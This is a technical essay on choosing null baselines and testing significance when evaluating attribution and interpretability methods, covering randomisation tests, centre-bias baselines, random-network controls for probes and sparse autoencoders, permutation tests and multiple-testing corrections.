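When a metric randomises a deep network's layers and rewards attributions for changing, noise can score better than a faithful attribution. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so features that the lower layers ignore stay irrelevant. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. Strong signals tend to stay influential too. If all the signals in one group are ten times as strong as those in another group of the same size, a theorem in the paper shows that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more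 to a randomised neuron's positive output. A faithful attribution should therefore keep some of its structure rather than change completely.

This explains why Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation test even though they clearly beat plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the output. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on an attribution, which seems right.

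A null's score also depends on how the evaluator generates it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each model score almost perfectly. With a fixed seed, the numbers are identical before and after the model changes, so their similarity is 1 and they fail. A uniform attribution fails for the same reason. In experiments by Stassin and colleagues, fresh random maps ranked well and a fixed central blob ranked poorly.

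Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages the attributions over 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing them. This made gradient methods look worse, as expected, but only narrowed the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Averaging also wouldn't catch attributions that are pure noise centred on zero, because averages of independent random maps are still unrelated to each other after the evaluator rescales them.

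The other repair measures complexity instead of similarity. It sorts the attribution's values into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and compares the entropy before and after randomising the whole model:

$$\frac{\xi_{\text{after}}-\xi_{\text{before}}}{\xi_{\text{before}}}$$

A faithful attribution should become more disordered, giving a positive score. Random attributions are equally disordered either way, so they score about zero, which gives this version a usable floor. A uniform attribution falls into a single bin, so its entropy is zero and its score is 0/0. In Hedström and colleagues' experiments, no method did best on every network and dataset.

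### Stability

Stability metrics measure how much an attribution changes when the evaluator alters the input slightly. Max-sensitivity takes the largest change over several small alterations, and average sensitivity takes the mean. Lower values are better.

A uniform attribution never changes, so it gets a perfect score of zero on stability metrics. Random attributions redrawn each time are extremely unstable, so they score badly. Stassin and colleagues confirmed both predictions, using their central blob as the constant attribution. The two nulls are equally uninformative about the model but score at opposite ends of the scale. An evaluator who tested only random attributions would wrongly conclude that stability metrics detect uninformative explanations, so the constant null is the one to report.

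A correct attribution often can't be as stable as the uniform attribution. If the first input of the toy model rises from 1 to 1.1, its removal effect rises from 4 to 4.4, and a correct attribution has to change too. Stability is therefore useful for choosing between attributions that are about equally faithful, but ranking by stability alone would put the uniform attribution first.

### Infidelity

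Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019 together with max-sensitivity, measures whether attributions predict the right amounts. In terms of removed sets, it is the average squared difference between the summed attribution and the removal effect:

$$\text{infidelity}=\text{average over }S\text{ of }\big(A(S)-E(S)\big)^2$$

Lower infidelity is better, and a correct attribution of an additive model scores 0. Random attributions make a poor null baseline for this metric because their score depends on the scale of their values. Shuffling the toy model's own values gives an average infidelity of 3.33 over all pairs of features. Multiplying those values by ten raises the average to 2,193, and almost any method would look good in comparison.

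The all-zero attribution, which predicts that removing features never changes the output, avoids this choice of scale. Its infidelity is the average squared removal effect, which the evaluator can calculate from model outputs the test already requires. This average is 26.67 for pairs in the toy model. Dividing a method's infidelity by this average and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the all-zero attribution's error that the method removes.

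| Attribution | Infidelity over pairs | Share of the all-zero error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (4, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 100% |
| One shuffle (3, 4, 1, 2) | 1.33 | 95% |
| Uniform (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 1.67 | 94% |
| Average of all 24 shuffles | 3.33 | 88% |
| Reversed (1, 2, 3, 4) | 6.67 | 75% |
| Correct, rescaled to add up to 1 | 21.6 | 19% |
| All zeros | 26.67 | 0% |

The rescaled attribution has every feature in the right proportion but does little better than all zeros, because infidelity depends on the magnitudes of the attributions. Many methods return scores on an arbitrary scale, so a poor result may mean only that nobody converted the scores to the units of the output.

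Even the reversed attribution removes 75% of the error, because its scores have the right average. To test whether a method has found the important features, an evaluator should therefore also compare it with the uniform attribution that has the lowest infidelity. This stricter baseline is not strictly a null, because it uses the model's average removal effect. For the toy model, it gives every feature 2.5. The shuffle (3, 4, 1, 2) has 20% less error than this uniform attribution, the average shuffle has twice as much, and the reversed attribution has four times as much.

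## Choosing a null that matches the method being tested

A heatmap can score higher than random numbers without containing any information about the model. It may score higher because it is smooth, while the random numbers are speckled, or because it is bright in the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put their subject. The null should therefore share these properties with the heatmap, just as a placebo in a drug trial has to look like the drug.

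Every null discards some information and keeps the rest, so beating it shows only that the discarded information helped. To claim that a heatmap reflects what a model learned, a researcher needs a null that shares the heatmap's other properties. This often takes more than one null.

### Noise, shuffles and matched sets

Independent noise is the simplest null. *EvalAttAI* (2023) replaces the attribution map with Gaussian noise and rates a method well if removing its top pixels lowers the model's accuracy faster than removing the noise map's top pixels. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) give each pixel a random score between 0 and 1. They draw these scores once per image and use them for every method, so a lucky draw affects all methods equally. Noise shares only the number of features with the attribution it replaces, so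 beating it supports only the weak claim that the attribution isn't noise.

Shuffling the method's own scores across features keeps their distribution, which noise centred on zero may not match. The difference matters for metrics that depend on the size or sign of the scores, such as infidelity. It also matters for correlation metrics when the evaluator removes features by coin flip, because shuffled positive scores then have an average correlation well above zero and centred noise does not. A method that returns only positive scores could therefore score far above the noise but no better than its own shuffles. For metrics that use only the order of the features, the two nulls are equivalent unless the method gives many features the same score.

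If an explanation selects a set of features without ranking them, the null should select a random set of the same size. In the toy model, removing the three most important features lowers the output by 9. Removing three random features lowers it by 7.5 on average, but removing one lowers it by only 2.5, so a single-feature null would make the explanation look better than it is.

A null may need to match an explanation's structure as well as its size. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes explanations that highlight single words or word pieces from those that highlight interacting pairs or spans, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it. If an explanation selects a five-word span from both the claim and the evidence, a fair null selects a random span of the same length from each. Ten scattered words would be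 a poor match because deleting them breaks up the sentences in ten places. A stricter null might also exclude words like "the", which anyone could guess rarely matter without examining the model.

### Smooth heatmaps and pixel noise

Grad-CAM, a popular method for image models, scores the cells of a coarse grid deep inside the network and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a network that classifies defects on silicon wafers from 64 × 64 pixel maps, and its grid had only 2 × 2 cells. The highest-scoring pixels of such a heatmap form a solid patch, while those of a noise map are scattered across the image. A deletion metric therefore compares the effect of removing a solid patch with the effect of removing scattered pixels.

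A small example shows that this can matter a lot. Take a row of eight pixels that form four neighbouring pairs, each worth 1 to the model's output. The evaluator removes four pixels, either as a solid block in a random position or scattered at random. Neither choice uses any information about the model, but the average fall in output differs:

| How the two pixels in a pair combine | Solid block | Scattered pixels |
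|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 1.60 | 0.86 |
| Their effects add up | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The model needs both | 2.40 | 3.14 |

When either pixel in a pair is enough for the model, removing scattered pixels usually leaves one of the two in place, so a smooth random heatmap does almost twice as well as pixel noise. When the model needs both pixels, removing scattered pixels disrupts more pairs, and pixel noise does better.

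Both effects are plausible in photographs. Gevaert and colleagues point out that removing single pixels removes very little information if the surrounding pixels are intact. They also warn that masking pixels can add fine-grained artefacts unlike anything in the training data. Scattered masked pixels presumably add more of these artefacts than one masked patch does.

Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, compared pixel noise with a smooth map that is brightest in the centre and fades outwards. These are their deletion scores, where lower is better:

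| Images | Pixel noise | Smooth centre map |
|---|---|---|
| VisA (industrial defects) | 0.956 | 0.986 |
| Real-IAD (industrial defects) | 0.927 | 0.922 |
| CAMELYON16 (crops of tumour tissue) | 0.899 | 0.946 |

The differences on the two industrial datasets are within the margin of error. On the tumour crops, the smooth map did clearly worse than noise, even though its central position should have helped. On these crops, the choice of null can change whether a real method beats the baseline. HSIC, which measures how strongly the output depends on masking each region, scored 0.907, which was no better than pixel noise but clearly better than the smooth map.

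Gevaert and colleagues found a related split among real methods when they compared 14 of them with random scores on eight datasets. On high-resolution images, coarse methods such as Grad-CAM did well on some metrics, while fine-grained methods did well on others. These included DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. They suggest the difference in granularity could be the cause. In a worked example on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most metrics but did much worse on IROF, which divides the image into about 100 segments and removes whole segments for every method. DeepSHAP also won on a metric that removes single pixels until the prediction changes, so the shape of the removed area can't fully explain its wins.

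The values that replace removed pixels probably matter too. Blurring an isolated pixel gives it roughly the colour of its neighbours, which removes very little information, while blurring a large patch can erase an object. Jia and colleagues found that their ranking of model families reversed when they blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero.

There are several ways to build a null as smooth as the method:

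- Blur a noise map until its patches are about as large as the heatmap's.
- If the method scores grid cells or image segments, shuffle the scores among them before enlarging the map. A 2 × 2 grid allows only 24 arrangements, one of which is the real one, so this null shows little on a single image.
- Rotate the finished heatmap by 180 degrees. This keeps every score, the smoothness and each score's distance from the centre. It fails only if the heatmap is nearly symmetrical, because the rotated copy is then almost the same map.

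### The centre of the picture

*On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (2015) describes the photographer's centre bias, the tendency to place objects of interest near the centre of a composition. A fixed blob in the centre exploits this bias without using the model or the image.

The pointing game shows how much the habit is worth. In this test, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point falls on an object of the named class. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it along with a baseline that always points at the centre. The paper also reports results for a difficult subset, in which the objects of the named class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one object of another class is present. These are some of the hit rates, in percent:

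| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP (CNN-S network) | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| Gradient (GoogLeNet) | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop (GoogLeNet) | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

LRP's hit rate of 68.1% on VOC07, a set of everyday photographs, is slightly lower than the rate from always pointing at the centre of the image. A random point would be a much weaker null, since its hit rate is the share of the image that counts as a hit. In the difficult subset, that share is below a quarter, not counting the 15-pixel margin the test allows around each object, but pointing at the centre still hits 42.6% of the time. The centre is much easier to beat on COCO, where scenes are more cluttered and hits are judged by object outlines instead of boxes.

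Other studies have found the same pattern. In *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (2016), the proposed method beat a random baseline in every category but was only slightly better on average than always choosing the centre. Danese and colleagues measured how often a map scores a pixel inside the annotated region higher than one outside it. Random numbers would score 0.5 on this measure. On the tumour crops, their centre map scored 0.681. Six methods, including RISE at 0.620 and LIME at 0.599, beat random numbers but scored below the centre map. On whole microscope slides, which are not framed around a tumour, the centre map scored only 0.564 and the paper's own method scored 0.949.

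These tests compare heatmaps with human annotations, so they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The centre blob is also useful for faithfulness metrics, because a model trained on centred photographs will often depend on the centre. For the same reason, a faithful heatmap may only tie with the blob. A tie shows that the evaluation doesn't distinguish the method from a fixed guess, but it doesn't prove the method wrong.

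### Edge maps and explanations of other inputs

Gevaert and colleagues suggest an edge detector as an alternative null, although they use random scores in their own experiments. Unlike a centre blob, an edge detector depends on the image. It marks the pixels where brightness changes sharply, so it traces the outlines of objects without using the model. Many fine-grained heatmaps also trace outlines, which is why people find them convincing. If such a heatmap can't beat an edge map, there is no evidence that its outlines come from the model. The edge map may need blurring first if the method under test produces smooth patches.

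The opposite approach keeps the model and changes the input. The evaluator takes the method's explanation of another input, ideally one with the same predicted class, and grades it as though it explained the current one. This tests whether the explanation is specific to its input, though the borrowed explanation isn't strictly a null because it contains information about the model. A method could do well on average by highlighting whatever the classifier usually relies on, such as the centre of a picture or the first sentence of a document, and this comparison would reveal it.

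The comparison is demanding, and it can be unfair to a method when the model treats two inputs alike. If the toy model's first input is 2 instead of 1, its removal effects become (8, 3, 2, 1). These have a correlation of 0.91 with the original effects of (4, 3, 2, 1), so an explanation borrowed from the original input does nearly as well as the correct one.

### Explaining a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, because attributions, sparse autoencoders and several other techniques can return plausible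 explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes running the whole analysis on randomised versions of the network and accepting a finding only if the real network does better.

The paper demonstrates this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's internal activations. In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, which would normally count as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But the researchers also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and at no layer were the real model's results statistically distinguishable from those of the copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. A random network preserves much of the information in its input words, and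 a probe can use that information.

A third experiment shows why it matters which weights the researcher randomises. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers at the model's input, already explained about 45% of the variance. The researchers therefore kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. At the last layer, the trained model did clearly better than the random versions, which explained about 38%. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, they would have credited the upper layers with geographic information that was already in the input.

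Full randomisation removes everything the network learned, so beating this null doesn't show which part of training mattered. The paper lists narrower alternatives, such as reinitialising one block of layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained copy. It also describes correcting dead-salmon errors as a low bar. A probe that beats every random network still shows only that the information is present. Raskutti and colleagues would call this statistical relevance, which differs from functional relevance, where the output depends on the feature.

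Beating a random network also doesn't single out one explanation. The paper gives the example of a network with two internal parts, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is 1 if either part is 1. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both predict the output perfectly. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene, for example by forcing A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which the explanation based on B alone doesn't predict.

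To apply this procedure to attributions, the evaluator should grade the random model's attribution against the original model. The paper grades each explanation against the network it came from, which makes sense for a probe because the question is what training added to the network. With a faithfulness metric, however, a perfect method would always tie with this null. If random weights of (2, 5, 1, 3) replace the toy model's weights, the correct attribution becomes (2, 5, 1, 3), and its correlation with the new removal effects is again 1. Against the original model, the same attribution scores only 0.08.

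Comparing a trained model with a random network keeps the architecture, input and explanation method the same, but it can't rule out that any competent model would have produced the same explanation. Ruling that out requires a null from another trained model, like the borrowed explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to split a network's activity into meaningful features. Its encoder selects a few active features from many thousands. Its decoder stores a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active ones to reconstruct the original activity. Researchers can build a null by randomising either the network or the autoencoder.

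Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. A language model then described each feature in words, and they tested whether the description was good enough to identify text that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for small models.

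They also ran a control that gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random embedding, so that words had no consistent identity. Its scores were close to chance. The two nulls suggest that much of the interpretability score comes from features that recognise particular words, whose identity a random network can preserve. A different measure did separate trained from random networks. Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers.

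Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One baseline freezes the decoder's directions at random values and another freezes the encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, may learn but must keep each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These are results for the language model Gemma-2-2B:

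| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. The two columns come from different autoencoder designs.

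On these two measures, only the soft-frozen baseline comes close to the fully trained autoencoders, although Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match them. Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular target, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal, so its results are weaker evidence against the metrics than a match by a fully frozen baseline would be.

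On another test, which picks the single feature that best identifies a concept such as sentiment, the frozen decoder did match the fully trained autoencoder at one setting. Both scored 0.70, while the frozen encoder scored 0.65 and guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance. A fair null for this test therefore needs as many random features as the trained autoencoder has, for the same reason that a random set of words has to match the explanation in size.

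The paper's other experiment used artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance, which supports the claim that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

A trained decoder can still contain information that a random one lacks. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used each as the starting point for another algorithm that searches for the true features. With one autoencoder design, the trained decoder started at a recovery score of 0.87 and reached 0.94 within five rounds. The random one started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to catch up. The trained decoder's advantage was smaller with two other designs, and both starting points eventually led to the same solution.

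### Matching the null to the claim

HSIC's results on the tumour crops show that the nulls have no simple order from easy to hard, so it is worth running each one that is relevant to the claim. Most require no retraining.

| Claim to support | Null to use | What the null cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The scores contain some information about which features matter | Shuffle of the method's own scores | An advantage from smoothness, position or visible outlines |
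| The selected words matter more than their number implies | Random sets of the same size and structure | A general preference for informative words |
| The heatmap finds the right place, beyond being smooth and central | The same heatmap rotated by 180 degrees, plus a centre blob | Outlines that are visible without the model |
| The explanation depends on the model as well as the image | Edge detector, and the method run on a randomised model | An explanation that would fit any competent model |
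| The explanation is specific to this input | Explanation of another input with the same prediction | Errors that the method makes on every input |
| Training created the structure found inside the network | The same analysis with the relevant layers randomised | Other explanations that fit equally well, or information that the network never uses |

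## Testing whether a score is above the null

A method can beat a well-chosen null by luck. The toy model's shuffled attribution (3, 4, 1, 2) contains no information about which features matter, yet its correlation with the removal effects is 0.6. A floor of zero is an average over many shuffles, and a single shuffle can score far from it, so an evaluator needs to know how widely the null's scores vary to judge a method's score.

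### How far random scores stray from zero

For shuffled attributions, the spread has a simple formula. Let $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde e_i$ be the deviations of the scores and removal effects from their averages, and let $S_a$ and $S_e$ be the sums of their squares. Averaged over all shuffles $\sigma$ of $d$ features,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde a_{\sigma(i)}^2\big]=\frac{S_a}{d},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde a_{\sigma(i)}\tilde a_{\sigma(j)}\big]=-\frac{S_a}{d(d-1)}\quad(i\neq j)$$

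The second average is negative because a feature that receives a high score leaves lower ones for the rest. Squaring the numerator of the correlation and substituting these averages gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \tilde a_{\sigma(i)}\tilde e_i\Big)^2\Big]=\frac{S_aS_e}{d-1}$$

The squared denominator of the correlation is $S_aS_e$, so the variance of the correlation is $1/(d-1)$ and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d-1}$. In the toy model, the squares of the 24 correlations add up to 8, which gives a variance of 8/24 = 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.58, matching the formula. With eight features the standard deviation is 0.38, and with 98 it is 0.10.

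The standard deviation depends only on the number of features, but the exact shape of the distribution also depends on the values. *Analytic Formulas for the Sample Moments of the Sample Correlation over Permutations* (Jaffrey and Dushkoff, 2020) shows how to derive the distribution's moments from those of the data. With many features, the shape approaches a normal curve, as *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains, so about 95% of shuffles over 98 features should score between −0.2 and 0.2.

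In an additive model, faithfulness correlation over all feature sets of one size equals the correlation between the attributions and the single-feature effects, so it has the same standard deviation. In other models, the evaluator multiplies that standard deviation by the ceiling.

### More sets or more inputs

Testing more feature sets doesn't reduce this spread. A particular random vector may happen to resemble the removal effects, and extra sets only measure that resemblance more precisely. Sampling $M$ sets instead of using all of them adds some spread, so the variance is roughly

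$$\frac{1}{d-1}+\frac{1}{M}$$

With eight features and 100 sampled sets, the standard deviation is about 0.39, and no number of sets can bring it below 0.38.

For training data attribution with 50,000 examples, the first term is negligible, so the number of subsets determines the spread. A random attribution's LDS on one test example has a standard deviation of about 0.14 with 50 subsets and 0.10 with 100. The same applies to feature attribution when a model has many inputs. *VARSHAP* drew 100 sets per input for its faithfulness correlation. With that many sets, a random attribution's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, even with thousands of features.

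Smooth heatmaps have fewer independent scores than pixels. A 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so with enough sets, shuffled pixel scores have a standard deviation of only 0.004. A random heatmap enlarged from a 7 × 7 grid has only 49 independent scores, and its standard deviation can be as high as 0.14. If a smooth heatmap is tested against shuffled pixels, a chance result will therefore look highly significant.

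Averaging over inputs reduces the spread, as long as each input gets its own shuffle. For 500 inputs with eight features each, the standard deviation of the average is 0.38/√500 = 0.017.

Reusing one random vector for every input can undo most of this gain. If two inputs have similar removal effects, a vector that happens to suit one will also suit the other. The correlation between the null's scores on two inputs equals the correlation $c$ between their removal effects. If $c$ is the average over all pairs of $n$ inputs, the variance of the average score is

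$$\frac{1}{d-1}\left[\frac1n+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)c\right]$$

With $c$ = 0.2, the standard deviation for 500 inputs is 0.17, ten times as large as with separate shuffles. Loan applications could easily be this similar, because a model may rely on income and debt for almost every applicant. A paper that computes its one "random" row from one fixed vector could then report a baseline score of 0.2 or −0.2 by chance.

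### A permutation test

The following procedure compares a method with its null without assuming a normal curve or an additive model:

1. Compute the method's average score over all inputs.
2. Draw a new null attribution for every input, score it exactly as the method was scored, and average the results. This includes using the same feature sets, replacement values, software and treatment of undefined scores.
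3. Repeat step 2 until there are $B$ null averages, and count the number $b$ that are at least as good as the method's average.
4. Compute the p-value, $p=(1+b)/(B+1)$.
5. On each input, subtract the average null score from the method's score, and report the average difference with a confidence interval.

Null runs for correlation metrics take very little computation. The evaluator already has the removal effects and only needs to add up new scores, so 999 null runs are practical. Deletion metrics take more computation because the model must be run again for each random order.

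The extra 1 in step 4 keeps the p-value from being too small. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that many genetics papers and software packages used $b/B$ instead. If the method is no better than the null, its score is one more random draw, equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking. The chance that at most $b$ null scores are higher is therefore $(b+1)/(B+1)$. With 20 null runs, an evaluator who uses $b/B$ and a 5% threshold would declare such a method significant 9.5% of the time.

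The error is worse when there are many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula in step 4 is exact when the random permutations give distinct arrangements that all differ from the original. When repeats are possible, as they usually are, the formula gives p-values that are slightly too large.

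For the toy model, an evaluator can list all 24 arrangements. Five of them, including the shuffle itself, score at least 0.6, so the shuffle's p-value is 5/24 = 0.21. The correct attribution has a p-value of 1/24 = 0.04, the lowest possible with four distinct scores. With three features, a single input cannot give a p-value below 1/6, however good the method.

The test counts null scores directly, so it also works for metrics with lopsided distributions. One example is the F-AUROC of Siegel and colleagues, for which comparing a score with 0.5 would be too lenient.

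### The size of the advantage

A tiny advantage over the null can still produce a small p-value. With 500 inputs of eight features each, an average correlation of 0.05 is about three standard deviations above zero, but an attribution with a correlation that weak is of little practical use. Step 5 is therefore to report the size of the difference.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) uses this kind of paired comparison. For each of 30 sales series, the researchers masked parts of the input in order of attributed importance and tracked how far the forecast moved. They repeated this in random order and tested whether the average gap between the two curves differed from zero. The attributed order clearly beat the random order, whether they masked parts of the input or revealed them. Pairing helps with such metrics because some forecasts move easily whatever is masked,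 and subtracting the random curve for the same series removes that variation.

For correlation metrics, the expected null score is zero on every input, so subtracting a single random score only adds noise. If a method's scores on eight-feature inputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, subtracting one random score from each raises the standard deviation to 0.48. Averaging the $B$ null scores for each input before subtracting avoids this.

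The bootstrap gives an interval for the average difference without assuming a normal distribution. The evaluator draws inputs at random from the original list, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the original, then computes the average difference. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. If the inputs come in clusters, such as several scans of one patient, the evaluator should draw whole clusters.

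The bootstrap interval can also disagree with the p-value. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) notes that a permutation test checks whether two quantities are independent, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose a method finds the important features but gets all the signs wrong on a random half of the inputs, so it scores 0.9 on one half and −0.9 on the other. Its true average is zero, but its average over 500 inputs has a standard deviation of 0.040, compared with 0.017 for the null. At the 5% level, the permutation test would put this method above the null about a quarter of the time. That is correct in the sense that the scores contain information about the model, but the method has no advantage on average, and the bootstrap interval would usually include zero.

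LDS needs a different interval because every test example uses the same training subsets and retrained models. An unusual batch of subsets affects all the test examples together, so resampling test examples alone makes the interval too narrow. In one analysis, Vary and colleagues divide the subsets into 20 groups, recompute the result with each group left out in turn, and estimate the uncertainty from how much the result changes.

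### Choices that raise the floor

The zero floor applies to a plain correlation that the evaluator chose in advance. Some common ways of processing scores raise it, as these averages for random attributions of eight features show:

| What the evaluator reports | Average for random attributions |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 |
| Squared correlation | 0.14 |
| Absolute value of the correlation | 0.30 |
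| Best of 20 attributions, chosen separately for each input | 0.71 by a normal approximation |
| Best of 20 sets of attributions, chosen by average over 500 inputs | 0.03 |

With random attributions on eight features, the average squared correlation equals the variance, 1/7, and the average absolute correlation is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.3. Averaging over more inputs doesn't lower either figure, because squaring or taking absolute values stops negative correlations from cancelling positive ones. A paper that reports an average absolute correlation of 0.3 on eight features may therefore have done no better than random.

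Taking absolute values *before* computing the correlation leaves the floor at zero, because the shuffling argument applies to any two lists of numbers.

The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an expected best correlation of 0.71. This is slightly too high because a correlation can't exceed 1. If the random scores themselves come from a normal distribution, the exact figure is about 0.67. An evaluator who tries 20 settings on each input and keeps the best score for each can therefore get a high average correlation from noise. Choosing one setting for all 500 inputs is much safer, because the settings' averages over that many inputs differ so little.

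Tuning a method on the metric that later grades it is a form of this selection. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the settings of several training-data attribution methods and measured LDS each time. For one version of influence functions, increasing a regularisation setting from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. This gain probably wasn't luck, because LDS usually rose smoothly to a single peak as the setting changed, whereas selection from noise would produce a jagged curve. But a tuned method can beat an untuned one for reasons unrelated to the quality of either. The best settings also differed between datasets, so copying settings from an earlier paper is not a fair substitute for tuning. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose the regularisation without retraining any models or using the final score.

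When a method's score is the best of several attempts, the null score can be selected the same way. Researchers often try many prompts on a small test set, report the best accuracy, and compare it with the expected accuracy of one random guesser. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) instead compares it with the expected best accuracy among as many random guessers as there were prompts. On 100 two-choice questions, trying ten prompts raises this baseline from 50% to 57.5%. In the paper's experiments, the best of up to 200 prompts beat the single-guesser baseline in 255 of 288 cases, but 56 of those 255 fell below the stronger baseline.

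The same correction works for attributions. In each null run, the evaluator draws as many random attributions as there were settings and keeps the best by the same rule. If the tries are independent and a single null has a probability $p$ of matching the reported score, the best of $t$ nulls has a probability of

$$p_{\max}=1-(1-p)^t$$

Correcting for 20 tries raises a p-value of 0.01 to 0.18. This correction is probably too strict for most tuning, because different settings of one method usually give similar attributions. Choosing the settings on some inputs and reporting the score on others avoids the need for the correction. With LDS, the reported score should also come from new training subsets and models newly trained on them, because all the test examples share the same subsets and models.

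Running many separate tests has a similar effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports more than 30 tests, two of which had p-values below 0.05. As the paper notes, about that many would be expected if every null hypothesis were true. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and counts the first $k$ results as significant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately omits such a correction in one demonstration. It correlates many summary measures of a random network's activity with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and some of the correlations are nominally significant.

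Correcting for multiple tests also requires more null runs. If only one of 30 tests is significant, its p-value must be at most 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, but the lowest possible p-value with 99 null runs is 0.01. The evaluator would need at least 599 null runs.

### Retraining noise and the ceiling

A good method can fail to beat the null if the measurements are too noisy. This is a particular problem for LDS because training is random.

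Vary and colleagues analyse the effect by splitting each measured output into a part $F(S)$, which is the expected output after training on subset $S$, and a random error. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of the first part across subsets, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the error. Averaging $R$ retrainings per subset gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,\text{measured output})=\operatorname{Cov}(A,F),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{measured output})=\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}$$

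The error is unrelated to the attributed sums $A$, so it doesn't change the covariance. It increases only the denominator of the Pearson version of LDS, which divides the score by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, with $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$. A random attribution's average covariance is already zero, so noise moves a real method's score towards the random baseline without moving the baseline itself.

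Even an attribution that predicted every expected output perfectly would therefore score below 1. These are its scores at the median values of $\lambda$ that Vary and colleagues estimated:

| Training task | $\lambda$ | One retraining | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (image classification) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| QNLI (matching questions with answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
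| WikiText-2 (language modelling) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

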